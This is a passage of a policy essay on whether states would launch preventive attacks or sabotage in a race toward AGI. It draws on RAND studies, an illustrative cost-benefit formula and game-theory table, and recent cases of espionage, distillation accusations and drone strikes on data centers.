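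The Chinese government might spy on American laboratories whether it was frightened of American AI or content to copy it. The United States therefore could not infer alarm from espionage alone.

Uncertainty about AGI has a similarly mixed effect. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that it could create especially strong pressure for preventive action, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they do not know how large or near the danger is. Nuclear history includes both responses. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria before it had operated, while the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program under Kennedy and decided against it under Johnson in September 1964.

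*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare for the worst rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It recommends a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. If an attack on American data centers would achieve little, a rival has less reason to try one, however frightened it is. Usefully, this advice does not depend on what the rival believes about AGI, but spare capacity and stronger protection cost money that companies would rather spend on new models.

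### Four variables that decide whether an attack makes sense

Burdette and Demelash (2025), also at RAND, asked more generally when a state would go to war over AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they concluded that the probability is low, and that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding.

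Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework.

Whether alarm leads to an attack depends first on how much leaders expect AI to shift the balance of power. They are most tempted to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that whoever is first will stay ahead. Clark points out that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to have time to catch up.

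Whether alarm leads to a response also depends on how well the available methods of prevention would work. An attack is less useful if the builder has dispersed, hardened and duplicated its data centers, as Burdette and Demelash recommend for cases where progress depends on very large sites.

Those methods also carry risks, including retaliation and, in the worst case, a general war that could destroy the attacker just as the AI it feared might.

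Finally, leaders consider whether conflict with the rival is inevitable. They may expect the rival to start a war once it is stronger, or to make demands they could not accept. A government that thinks it could live with a stronger rival has little to gain from attacking it now. Whether the two states are enemies or allies affects this judgment.

A simplified formula, which is not Burdette and Demelash's own, shows how the variables interact. An attack makes sense only if

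**p × h × s × L > C**

where p is the probability that the balance of power will shift, h the probability that the stronger rival would then use its power against the attacker, s the probability that an attack would prevent this, L the loss the attacker would otherwise suffer, and C the expected cost of attacking. Set L at 100. The other numbers below are invented.

| Option | p | h | s | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
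|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack on data centers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6 | 10 |
| Covert sabotage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

The open attack carries a 10 percent chance of a war as bad as the loss it is meant to prevent, so its expected harm is 10, which is more than its expected benefit. Covert sabotage is much less likely to work, but it passes the test because its expected harm is small. A leader who was certain of both the shift and the rival's hostility would set p and h at 1, which raises the expected benefit of the open attack to 30. The attack would then seem well worth the risk, even though the data centers had not changed.

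Clark therefore thinks that the risk of conflict depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI will transform the world. People who share that conviction could make an attack more likely by warning governments about AGI. But a government that hears nothing until AGI has almost arrived might panic, and it would have had no time to prepare alternatives to attacking.

### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

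Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that the country in front would start a preventive attack, though most discussion assumes that the country falling behind would. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and roughly what it could do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. The state with AGI might also expect it to make an attack more effective, which would raise s in the formula, and the victim's retaliation less damaging, which would lower C.

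The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but the Truman administration did not attack. It had few bombs in the early years, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. A monopoly therefore does not always lead to war, even between hostile powers. The case is weaker evidence about AGI, because the owner of an AGI might expect its advantage to keep growing as long as no one else had one.

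If Burdette and Demelash are right, the most dangerous time may be after one country has AGI and before the other does. The first country's achievement could almost immediately make an ordinary-looking buildout in the second country alarming.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic. It models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. These invented payoffs illustrate that structure. The American payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

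| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China refrains, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by refraining. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 2, when each would get 3 if both refrained. In the RAND model, cooperation likewise produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating.

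The model's result depends on the payoffs. A country might prefer to refrain from sabotage if it carried a serious risk of war, or if the country were a fast follower that would lose a source of technology. The model is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's finding because two states could sabotage each other for years without fighting a war, as Israel and Iran did for much of the 2010s.

### What governments have done so far

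The record of responses to AI buildouts is short, and covert action may be missing from it.

| Response | Nuclear example | AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off supplies | American pressure on France not to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant | Chip export controls |
| Espionage | The CIA's informant in Taiwan's program | Theft of AI trade secrets from American companies |
| Public accusation | The 2009 disclosure of Iran's plant at Fordow | Claims that Chinese companies copied American models |
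| Talks | European negotiations with Iran in 2003 | American and Chinese leaders' discussions in 2026 |
| Sabotage | Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz | No publicly known case |
| Military attack | Israel's bombing of Osirak | Data centers damaged in a war over other issues |

In the best-known espionage case, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. Ding had been working with Chinese technology companies and had founded one. The theft would have helped China build similar data centers but did not damage Google's. We can't infer a government's strategy from one engineer's conduct, but this conduct is what we would expect if China were following fast.

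American developers have also accused Chinese companies of distillation, which is training one model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Neither accuser is a neutral source, because both compete with these companies and Anthropic cited the copying as a reason for strict chip controls.

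If the accusations are accurate, China has less reason to attack American data centers, because its companies need the American models they learn from to stay online. Copying also shortens the American lead, which gives Chinese leaders less reason to expect permanent inferiority. But the shrinking lead could increase alarm in Washington, and Burdette and Demelash think a leading state's wish to preserve its advantage is the more likely cause of war.

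The United States and China have also held talks on AI, starting with an official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026), a research group in Washington. Four months later the two sides had still only agreed to set it up. Talks do not rule out more hostile measures, since governments also negotiated with Iran while sabotaging its nuclear program.

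Mazarr sees little sign that the United States or China is thinking about preventive attack. American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese views, as he reads them, describe experts who expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He is judging from what people say and write, however, and a government planning sabotage would try to keep it secret.

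Military forces have attacked data centers, but apparently not to stop anyone from developing AI. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The sites provided general computing services to customers such as banks. Iran's Fars news agency linked the attack in Bahrain to such centers' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran was also firing at air bases, ports and energy facilities around the Gulf.

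Mueller had anticipated such attacks, noting that in a war over Taiwan, either side might hit the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce it, even if fear of AI had played no part in starting the war. The Iranian attacks show that data centers are vulnerable and that a state at war may consider them worth hitting. They do not test Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's prediction, because that would require a state to attack an AI project because of what it was about to produce.
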